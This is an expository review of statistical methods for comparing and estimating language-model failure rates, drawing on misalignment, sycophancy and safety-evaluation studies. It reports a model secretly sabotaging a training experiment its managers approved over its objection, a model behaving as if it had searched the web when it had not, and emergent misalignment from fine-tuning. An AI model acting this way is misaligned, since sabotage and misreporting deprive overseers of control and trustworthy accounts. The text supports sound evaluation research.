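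Across 13 models, the effect of training on insecure code tended to grow with model size (a correlation of 0.67). It was 3.74 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and close to zero in the smallest models. In GPT-OSS-20B it was −0.97, meaning the copy trained on insecure code was rated as better aligned. A researcher who tested only the smallest models would have concluded that this training does no wider harm.

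With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, even if we treat models from the same family as independent. Most of the correlation comes from the few largest models. One of these is GPT-4o, for which Schreiber and Goldstein had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters.

The pattern was different when the models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code. All 12 models tested became significantly more misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The effect therefore had the same direction in every model fine-tuned on medical advice, but not in every model fine-tuned on insecure code. This may be because the medical data resembled the test more closely, since both involve people's safety.

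Misalignment can also appear at different points in training in different models. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. It came at step 8 of 40 in DeepSeek-V3.1 and at step 28 in the one Llama 3.1 70B run that showed the effect. Testing both at step 20 would have revealed significant misalignment only in DeepSeek, although both models were misaligned by the end.

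### Floors and ceilings

A treatment can't lower a model's rating much if that rating is already near the minimum. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task, in which a program rejected everything they submitted. With each action, the model rated its own strain from 1 to 7. Each model also had a tool described as resetting its internal state, which did nothing to help with the task.

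After using the tool, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lowered their ratings by 1.38 to 1.52 points on average, and GPT-5.1 by only 0.38. Szeider attributes the smaller drop to a floor. GPT-5.1's average rating started at 2.08, so it could fall by at most 1.08 points, while the other models started between 4.00 and 4.66 and had room to fall by at least 3. GPT-5.1's drop was 35% of the largest possible drop, and the others' were 38% to 51%. If the effect is expected to be proportional to the available room, most of the apparent difference between the models disappears.

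These are ratings, but failure rates have floors too. Szeider makes no claim about what the models feel.

Base rates also complicate a result in Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped an agent partway through a task, just after it had changed a database, and had another model take over. In some runs they undid the change, and in some they altered the record to report that the change had failed. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed, averaged over the two models:

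| | Change undone | Change still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Record reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Record reports failure | 45% | 38% |

A report of success lowers the completion rate by 17 points when the change isn't there and raises it by 10 when it is, a gap of 27 points. The gap was about 15 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 39 for GPT-5.5. The 95% interval for this 24-point difference between the models runs from 7 to 42 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

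Claude Sonnet 5 completed between 16% and 29% of tasks across the four conditions, and GPT-5.5 completed between 41% and 69%. When a model usually fails for other reasons, the record has less opportunity to affect the result, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5.5 relies more on the record. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore claim only that the gap has the same sign in both models. They also ran this experiment on six more models, where the gap ranged from 2 points in GPT-4o-mini, which could be due to chance, to 62 points in GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

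They had tried to avoid the problem by adjusting the difficulty so that each model would succeed between 25% and 75% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 fell below that range on the tasks used here, which involve everyday apps, but they kept it in the study with a warning. Choosing prompts on which every model has a moderate failure rate is a sensible precaution when comparing effects, but it changes the quantity being estimated, since those prompts may not be typical of ordinary use.

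A difference in size between two effects can also depend on whether one compares them in percentage points, ratios or log-odds, as it did in Pal's study of twelve models. But if a treatment raises one model's failure rate and lowers another's, as adding a threat did for GPT-5.4 and its mini version in AM-BENCH, the effects go in opposite directions on every scale.

### Similar models that react differently

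Some differences remain even after researchers consider base rates and tuning. In one experiment, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found one effect that carried over between small models and another that didn't. The experiment examined SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark in which a user objects to the model's answer. SycEval's developers had reported that objections cause more sycophancy when they come before the model answers than after.

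Gupta and colleagues noticed that the early objections always named an alternative answer, while the milder late ones didn't. They added late objections that named an alternative answer, which let them measure the effects of naming and timing separately. The table shows the percentage-point change in the follow rate, which is the share of responses that match the user's suggestion, right or wrong.

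| Model and type of question | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the follow rate every time, but the size of the increase ranged from 14 to 49 points. Objecting early lowered the follow rate in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama but raised it in Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. Whether an effect holds in another model appears to depend on the effect as well as on the models.

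When Gupta and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice experiment on Qwen3-4B, they got +13.5 and +21.0, within a point of the original figures, so the model's different behaviour wasn't a chance result. The effects varied much less between runs of one model than between models.

A floor effect could still have been responsible, because Qwen3-4B rarely gave up a correct answer on multiple-choice questions. It did so 2.0% of the time when the late objection named no answer and 1.0% when it named one. Almost all of the effect of naming an answer therefore came from questions the model had first got wrong, where following the user is an improvement. When we count only failures, naming an answer had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, but it raised Qwen2.5-3B's failure rate from 18.5% to 43.5%.

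On the free-text questions, Qwen3-4B followed a bare objection 35.6% of the time, so its follow rate had more room to fall. Objecting early still didn't lower that rate as it did Llama's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the exception is due to the model rather than a floor effect. That is the more likely explanation, although the free-text comparison is less tightly controlled because each model faced objections written in response to its own answer.

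Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, also found an effect that differed greatly between models of similar size. People tend to rate a claim as more true after seeing it repeatedly. To test whether language models do the same, the researchers had them act as social media users and read five news feeds that all included the same claim. The models then rated that claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows how much repetition changed the average rating.

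| Model | Truth | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Repetition raised Qwen's and Gemma's truth ratings by about a point but barely raised those of the other two models. The increases for Qwen and Gemma were almost equal, but only Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its ratings of importance, interest and sentiment. Truth ratings alone would not have shown this difference between the two models.

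Bouleimen and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect by repeating part of the analysis without the claims that already had very high ratings, and the results barely changed. Making the models' sampling less random also had little effect. They suggest that training decisions matter more here than size or model family, but their experiment doesn't test that directly because the four models differ in many ways.

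### "Significant in one model, not in another"

Researchers often compare effects across models by testing each model separately. A result is statistically significant at the usual level when its 95% interval excludes zero. Finding a significant effect in one model but not in another doesn't show that only the first model is affected.

Suppose a system prompt lowers flattery by 10 points in one model and by 6 in another, each with a standard error of 4. The 95% intervals run from about 2 to 18 and from about −2 to 14, so only the first effect is significant. But the question is whether the effects differ, and for that one needs the standard error of their difference. If the two results are independent, it is

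√(4² + 4²) = 5.7

The difference between the two effects is 4 points, with an interval from about −7 to 15, so the data are compatible with equal effects and even with a larger effect in the second model.

The study by Schreiber and Goldstein contains real examples. They fine-tuned each model with two random seeds and called misalignment consistent if the effect was significant both times. Here are four of the models:

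| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 (significant) | 1.21 (significant) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 (significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 (significant) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 (significant) |

With the first seed, Qwen3-235B and Llama had almost the same effect, but only Qwen's was significant. Averaged over both seeds, the effect was larger in Llama (1.5 points) than in Qwen (1.1). Schreiber and Goldstein still classify Qwen, but not Llama, as consistently misaligned, and they conclude that consistent misalignment appears only above 200 billion parameters. Part of this apparent threshold comes from sorting models by significance. The correlation they report between the effect and model size is better evidence,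 because it uses the effects themselves.

Sorting models by whether an effect is significant can also group the wrong ones together. In the repetition study, the effects on truth were significant in Gemma (+0.98) and Llama (+0.10) but not in GPT-5-nano (−0.04). Llama's effect is much closer to GPT-5-nano's than to Gemma's. It was significant because the study collected enough ratings to detect an effect of a tenth of a point.

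Researchers can test directly whether an effect differs between language models by including interaction terms in their statistical model. Bouleimen and colleagues did this for the effect of repetition, and the terms were significant.

With two models and a shared set of prompts, the calculation can be simpler. For prompt i, take the change in the first model's failure rate from control to treatment, and subtract the change in the second model's:

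dᵢ = (change in first model)ᵢ − (change in second model)ᵢ

The average of dᵢ over all prompts is the estimated interaction in percentage points. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the confidence interval around the average excludes zero, the effects in the two models differ by more than chance would explain.

Gupta and colleagues tested two models by moving the instruction on how to format the answer from the user's objection to the original question. This raised the rate of giving in to the objection by 19.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B, an interaction of 26.8 points. If the move had the same effect on both models, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.6% of the time (p = 0.0059).

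The effect in Qwen3-4B wasn't significant on its own (p = 0.10), and Gupta and colleagues don't treat the effect in Qwen2.5-3B as confirmed either. The evidence that the models differ is thus stronger than the evidence about how moving the instruction affects each one, and testing each model separately would have missed the difference. The instruction's wording also changed slightly with its position, but both models received the same two versions, so wording alone can't easily explain opposite effects.

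Gupta and colleagues compared the two models on the same 36 questions because each model had initially answered a different set correctly. Qwen2.5-3B had answered 42 correctly, and its average effect was 14.3 points over all 42 but 19.0 over the shared 36, which implies an average of about −14 points on the other six. If they had used a different set for each model, some of the measured interaction would have come from the difference in questions.

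Using the same prompts for both models can also make the test more precise. If the same prompts tend to produce large effects in both models, those effects partly cancel in dᵢ. In the flattery example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimated effects would reduce the standard error of the difference from 5.7 to 4.

Detecting a difference in an effect between two models usually takes much more data than detecting the effect itself. If the two estimates are independent and have the same standard error, the margin of error on their difference is 1.4 times as wide as the margin on either one, so narrowing it to the same width takes twice as many prompts. If the difference is also only half as large as the effect, detecting it as reliably takes eight times as many. A test large enough to find an effect will therefore often be too small to show whether the effect varies between models.

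A non-significant interaction doesn't show that two effects are equal, just as a non-significant effect doesn't show that there is no effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit set in advance. When they moved an instruction without rewording it in the free-text version of the benchmark, the follow rate fell by 5.1 points in Llama and rose by 0.7 in Qwen3-4B. The test ruled out anything but a small effect in Qwen3-4B, so they could conclude that the move made practically no difference in that model. The same approach can show that an effect holds in another model, if the researcher first decides how large a difference between models would matter.

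### Averages and small groups of models

An average over several models can hide opposite effects. Pakhomov and colleagues added a truthful note about an earlier mistake to an agent's history. On 47 cases where the final score didn't cover the mistake, the note lowered the average result across models by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. But it raised GPT-5.5's result by 7.8 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 10.6, and both intervals excluded zero.

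When all the models in a study do agree, the number of models limits what one can conclude. Suppose a share q of all models would show no effect or the opposite one. The chance that k randomly chosen models all show the expected effect is

(1 − q)^k

If an effect is absent in 53% of models, there is still a 5% chance that four models picked at random will all show it. Finding the effect in four out of four models therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that about half of all models lack it. Finding it in ten out of ten would rule out a share above 26%. Testing more prompts per model doesn't help with this, because it only makes the results for those models more precise.

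Researchers tend to test models from a few popular families. Models in the same family share training data and methods, so ten models from three families may provide little more evidence than one model from each. One test on a large reasoning model is better evidence of whether an effect holds in a new model of that kind than several more tests on small models.

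## When is the absolute rate needed?

Relative results can show a developer which of two training methods causes fewer failures. To decide whether to release a model, however, the developer needs to estimate how many failures users will encounter and how much harm those failures will do. A regulator setting a limit and a hospital planning how many staff should check a model's answers need the same kind of estimate.

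### From a rate to a number of failures

The basic calculation is

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate per use

Suppose people will use a model ten million times, and a new system prompt halves its failure rate. The result depends on the rate it started from:

| Rate before | Rate after | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
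| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 100 | 50 |

The risk ratio is 0.5 in every row, but the system prompt prevents 500,000 failures in the top row and 50 in the bottom one. If the developer can accept at most 1,000 failures, the model in the top row still fails far too often with the system prompt, while the model in the bottom row was already acceptable without it.

The failure rate the developer can accept depends on how much harm each failure does. Half a million cases of mild flattery might be tolerable, while 50 cases of real help with a weapon would not be. The acceptable rate also depends on how much people use the model. If a new version fails half as often but is used three times as much, the number of failures rises by half.

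*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to argue that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in expected failures. It estimates failure rates from each model's 9,000 responses to 90 prompts. The ratio between models changed with the definition of failure, partly because the broader definitions also counted gibberish.

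The rate has to be per use, but published rates often aren't. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from 2023, when Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful. At those rates, ten million similar uses would produce about 24,000 to 122,000 failures.

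### Rates from tests designed to find failures

Evaluators usually choose prompts that are likely to elicit failures, while most real use is ordinary. If a share w of real uses resembles the test prompts, then

rate in real use = w × rate on uses like the test + (1 − w) × rate on other uses

A safety test estimates the rate on uses like the test, but says nothing about w or the rate on other uses.

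Evaluators often acknowledge that their scores are not absolute failure rates. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain that Anthropic looked for the most concerning actions the models might take, not how likely the opportunities for those actions are in the real world. They warn, as Anthropic later did for Petri, against reading the auditor's scores in absolute terms, because the scores depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Each company also relaxed some of its safety filters for the exercise, so the results may not describe products such as ChatGPT.

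Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) express a similar reservation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one of their scenarios, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training experiment, but its managers have decided to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues call their frequencies a rough ballpark because they searched deliberately for failures and refined this scenario against a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate in another model might only mean that they hadn't found a version of the scenario in which it would also sabotage the experiment.

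Gemini's 55% rate comes from 20 runs, so its 95% interval is about 34% to 74%. How often such situations occur in real use is far more uncertain. Across ten million agent sessions, a 55% rate would mean 550 acts of sabotage if one session in 10,000 resembled the scenario, but only five or six if one in a million did. Developers can still use the result to study and fix a specific failure, which was the purpose of the search.

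OpenAI has data on both kinds of rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report how often GPT-5.4 produced disallowed content on a set of difficult prompts, which had led earlier models to fail, and how often it did so in ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

| Kind of content | Difficult prompts | Real use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
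| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.005% | – |

No single multiplier converts failure rates on the test into rates in real use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content more than twice as often as disallowed sexual content on the difficult prompts, but only about an eighth as often in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, its failure rate was 0.0% on the test, but its rate in real use was equivalent to about 1,100 failures in ten million responses.

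### What zero failures can rule out

Even if the test prompts were a perfect sample of real use, a test without failures would leave a wide range of possible rates. The highest rate p that would still produce a clean result (no failures in n independent trials) at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After zero failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With zero failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% at that confidence level, or 30,000 failures in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to 1,000 failures in ten million uses would require 30,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 10 would require three million.

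The limit is higher when a test set contains families of prompts built from the same template, since related prompts add less information than independent ones. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With 1,000 prompts in families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is about 294. If none of them produced a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100,000 failures in ten million uses. This calculation is only approximate.

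Tests that find no failures are also a poor basis for comparing models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% could complete 1,000 trials without failing, as would a model that never fails, but it would fail about 20,000 times in ten million uses.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur calculated what eight widely used evaluation suites could establish given their number of prompts, which ranged from 250 in XSTest to 2,100 in the version of SafetyBench that Kaur considered.

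The method compares two hypotheses: the model has a worrying failure rate p, or it has half that rate. A clean result is more likely if the lower rate is true, and the ratio of the two chances shows how far it should change an evaluator's mind:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The evaluator multiplies the prior odds of the worrying rate by this ratio. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Starting from even odds, a clean result on AdvBench would have these effects:

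| Worrying rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the worrying rate is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | falls from 50% to 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | falls from 50% to 44% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | falls from 50% to 49% |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is strong evidence at the top of the table but almost no evidence at the bottom, where that many prompts would probably produce no failures under either hypothesis.

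How much evidence a developer needs depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad and the initial odds are even, the likelihood ratio has to be 0.01 or lower. Kaur calculates that this takes a clean result on about 900 prompts for a worrying rate of 1%, 9,200 for 0.1% and 92,000 for 0.01%. The largest suite in the audit is big enough for a rate of 1%, but about 44 times too small for 0.01% and about 440 times too small for 0.001%.

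Kaur concludes that current test suites are adequate for frequent harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. If the worrying failure rate is below about 0.0014%, a clean result on 100,000 prompts couldn't halve the odds that the model has that rate. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

The same suites are even worse at comparing models. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench would detect it 23% of the time, and the largest suite 59%. Evaluators can't avoid the sample size problem by reporting only relative results, because a difference between two low failure rates is harder to establish than an upper limit on either one.

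The audit is based on sample sizes and assumed failure rates, so it doesn't measure the quality of the prompts. The suites also measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur acknowledges both limitations. They don't affect the main conclusion, since even an ideal set of 2,100 prompts would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

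Kaur's argument also applies to tests where an attacker adapts to the model's responses, and its implications are more encouraging there. Suppose a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have a dangerous ability and 10% of those that don't. One failed campaign would be as informative as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts for a harm with a worrying rate of 0.1%. To know the campaign's success rate, the evaluator would have to try it on a model known to have the ability, which developers rarely report doing. Such a campaign can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

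### Forecasting rare failures

Another way to study rare failures is to estimate each prompt's chance of causing one, even if it hasn't yet. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely response, it failed on 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 varied responses to each request, it failed at least once on 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

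Since 10,000 responses per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activations to make it fail more often, then corrected for the alteration. This is a form of importance sampling. The estimated failure rate for a prompt is the average over responses of

(1 if the response is a failure, otherwise 0) × (its probability in the original model / its probability in the altered model)

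Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1% in the altered model and 0.001% in the original. The evaluator samples from the altered model and counts each occurrence as a thousandth of a failure, because the original is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The response would appear about five times in 500 samples, which gives the correct estimate of 0.001%, although 500 samples from the original model would almost certainly not include it.

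The estimates broadly matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method worked on all five models, but each needed its own altered version, so an evaluator needs access to the model's weights. Each rate also applies to a particular prompt, and can be useless for a slightly reworded one. Phi-4's failure rate on one harmful request was about one in a million. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request in 25 ways, the worst version had a failure rate of 19%.

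In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set of prompts than they tested. They estimate the failure probability of each test prompt and extrapolate from the ten highest. If Q(n) is the failure probability exceeded by only one prompt in n, their method assumes that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

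Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. If Q is this threshold probability, −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 5.18, or a failure probability of 0.56%, for one prompt in 10,000. Applying it once more gives about 2.1% for one in 100,000. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts could therefore forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in 100,000.

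When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 uses. With 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

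Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, rather than the probability of any harmful response. In a smaller experiment with actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

The method worked on several Claude models, but Jones and colleagues fitted each forecast to that model's own test results and didn't use one model's trend to predict another's. They also assumed that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts would violate that assumption.

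### Estimating rates from real conversations

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate in real use is to start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an existing OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. They used a judge to check the responses for 20 kinds of failure, then used the same judge to measure the actual rates after the new model's release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

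These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Kind of failure | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
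| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Most forecasts for the three newer models were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Forecasts and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but that mainly shows that the simulation separates common failures from rare ones, and single categories can still have large errors. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, so a developer expecting 170 cases in ten million responses would have had 3,520.

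Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools worked. They estimate that the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied the product perfectly. They made the final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the actual rates.

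The forecasts predicted the direction of change better. Among disallowed-content categories where the rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's difficult prompts were right in 7, hardly better than guessing. A test made of difficult prompts can therefore be unreliable even for predicting whether a new model will fail more or less often in real use.

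However, the simulation didn't clearly beat the simplest forecast, that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories and no better on the overall measure. In 9 categories, the actual rate changed by less than half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was already a good estimate. Among the 11 categories with larger changes, where a developer most needs a warning, the simulation was more accurate in 8. The 9 categories with smaller changes are some of the best evidence that absolute rates can carry over between models, but only between successive models from one developer, in the same product and with similar users.

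The forecast and measured rates also depend on the judge. If the judge missed half of all failures in some category, both rates would be half the true rate, and the forecast would still look accurate.

Developers usually can't share user conversations with outside evaluators because the conversations are private, as OpenAI points out in a companion post. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and 64% of the time the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often. An outside group could use this method to get a rough estimate for OpenAI's chat models, but nobody has yet shown that it works as well for other developers' models.

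The accuracy a developer needs depends on how close the forecast is to the acceptable limit. If the limit is 1,000 failures and the forecast is 10, even a twentyfold underestimate wouldn't change the decision. If the forecast is 700, a 1.75-fold underestimate would. Planning only for the average error is dangerous. The actual rate of calculator hacking, for example, would have exceeded a limit of ten times the forecast, which would have seemed generous.

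Even a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing. If such a failure could be catastrophic, developers also need to test for it by trying to provoke it, even though those tests can't measure how often it will happen.

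## How should results be measured and reported so that others can compare and repeat them?

Other researchers can check or extend a result only if the evaluator designed the test well and published enough detail. The design matters most because some information, such as results for the same prompts under another condition, is hard to recover later.

### The same prompts in every condition

In a paired design, every model answers the same prompts under every condition. Suppose an evaluator runs the 400-prompt flattery test with and without a system prompt that tells the model to correct users' mistakes, and the failure rate falls from 20% to 12%. The two rates have standard errors of 2.0 and 1.6 points. If each condition had used different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

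√(2.0² + 1.6²) = 2.6 points

When the prompts are the same, the formula in Miller subtracts the variation that the two conditions share:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between a prompt's outcomes in the two conditions. With r = 0.5, the standard error is 1.8 points. An unpaired test would need almost twice as many prompts per condition to be equally precise.

These counts would produce roughly that correlation:

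| | Fails with the system prompt | Doesn't fail with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 36 | 44 |
| Doesn't fail without it | 12 | 308 |

The 344 prompts with the same outcome in both conditions don't affect the difference between the failure rates. Among the other 56, 44 failures disappear and 12 new ones appear, so there are 32 fewer failures, a drop of 8 percentage points. Readers can't reconstruct these counts from the two rates alone, so Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error.

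Sampling more responses to each prompt reduces the effect of chance variation between them, which pairing doesn't remove. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer 198 questions. The smallest difference that the test can detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one response per question to 7.5 points with ten.

Miller advises against removing chance by setting the temperature to zero, even if it would take less compute, because this changes the quantity being measured. Suppose a model picks between two one-word answers and has a 20% chance of picking the bad one on every prompt. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier answer, so its failure rate drops from 20% to 0%.

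*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between two models only when their credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) don't overlap. This rule is simple but too strict for paired data. For example, if two models fail on 20% and 14% of the same 400 prompts, their separate intervals are about 16% to 24% and 11% to 17%, which overlap. But if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the interval for the difference is about 2 to 10 percentage points, which excludes zero.

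*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, software that computes intervals suited to small samples and corrects model judges' results with prediction-powered inference. The basic form of this method takes the judge's rate for all responses and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts (human minus judge) on a random hand-checked sample. If the judge marks 20% of all responses as failures, but its rate on the sample is 2 percentage points higher than the human rate, the estimate becomes 18%. The interval also widens to reflect the small number of hand-checked responses.

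*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) is about ending a test early once there is enough evidence. To check that this doesn't distort the results, it compares each item's score in the shortened run with its score in the full run of 2,000 trials. An evaluator who stops early should publish the stopping rule, because stopping whenever a difference looks large exaggerates effects.

### Groups of related cases

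Running many conversations from a few scenarios can make a test look much more precise than it is. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from training data whether fine-tuning would make a model misbehave. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary chat data edited in different ways, then audited each resulting model with Petri. They ran 1,500 audits per model, using 100 starting instructions for each of 15 failure modes. A judge scored every audit from 1 to 10, where lower is better.

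| Version of GPT-4.1 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 2.82 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data | 2.95 |
| On a random half | 3.04 |
| On data filtered by a classifier | 2.94 |
| On data filtered with the help of forecasts | 2.91 |

Scores within a failure mode tend to be similar, so the 1,500 audits aren't independent. Chen, Lee and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap, which draws 15 failure modes at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the audits in each one, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over many draws gives the interval.

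This made the intervals 2.6 to 3.3 times as wide, and none of the fine-tuned versions then differed clearly from the original model. The version filtered with forecasts had an increase of 0.09, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.40. We would expect an interval three times as wide if there were a ninth as many independent audits, or about 170 instead of 1,500. A correlation of only 0.08 within each failure mode would be enough to cause this, according to the formula for the effective number of prompts.

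One comparison between fine-tuned versions still had an interval that excluded zero. The version made by filtering with forecasts scored 0.12 lower than the one trained on a random half, with an interval from −0.25 to −0.01. That interval is less than half as wide as the one for the comparison with the original model, although both comparisons use the same starting instructions. This may be because fine-tuning on chat data raises scores for some failure modes and lowers them for others in much the same way whichever edit the researchers use. That variation would then cancel in a comparison between two fine-tuned versions.

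The right grouping depends on what is being estimated. The narrower interval is enough if only these 15 failure modes matter. Anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning makes GPT-4.1 worse in general needs the wider interval, and adding failure modes narrows it much more than adding starting instructions does.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In another part of the study, models answered 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, and an increase of half a percentage point could be significant. Since almost any fine-tuning changes a model slightly, Chen, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six harmless datasets as well. They counted an increase in misbehaviour only if it was significant and clearly exceeded the changes caused by the harmless training. A model fine-tuned on harmless data is therefore a better control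 for this kind of experiment than one that has not been fine-tuned.

### Model, condition and interaction in one analysis

When a test has several models, conditions and groups of prompts, a hierarchical model can analyse them together. Here "model" means a set of equations, not a language model. A common form is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + language model + condition + (language model × condition) + prompt

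The term in brackets is the interaction. The prompt term stands for how strongly each prompt induces failure, and the analysis treats the prompts as a random sample from a larger population. Each prompt has the same term in every condition and language model, so the analysis uses the fact that results are paired by prompt.

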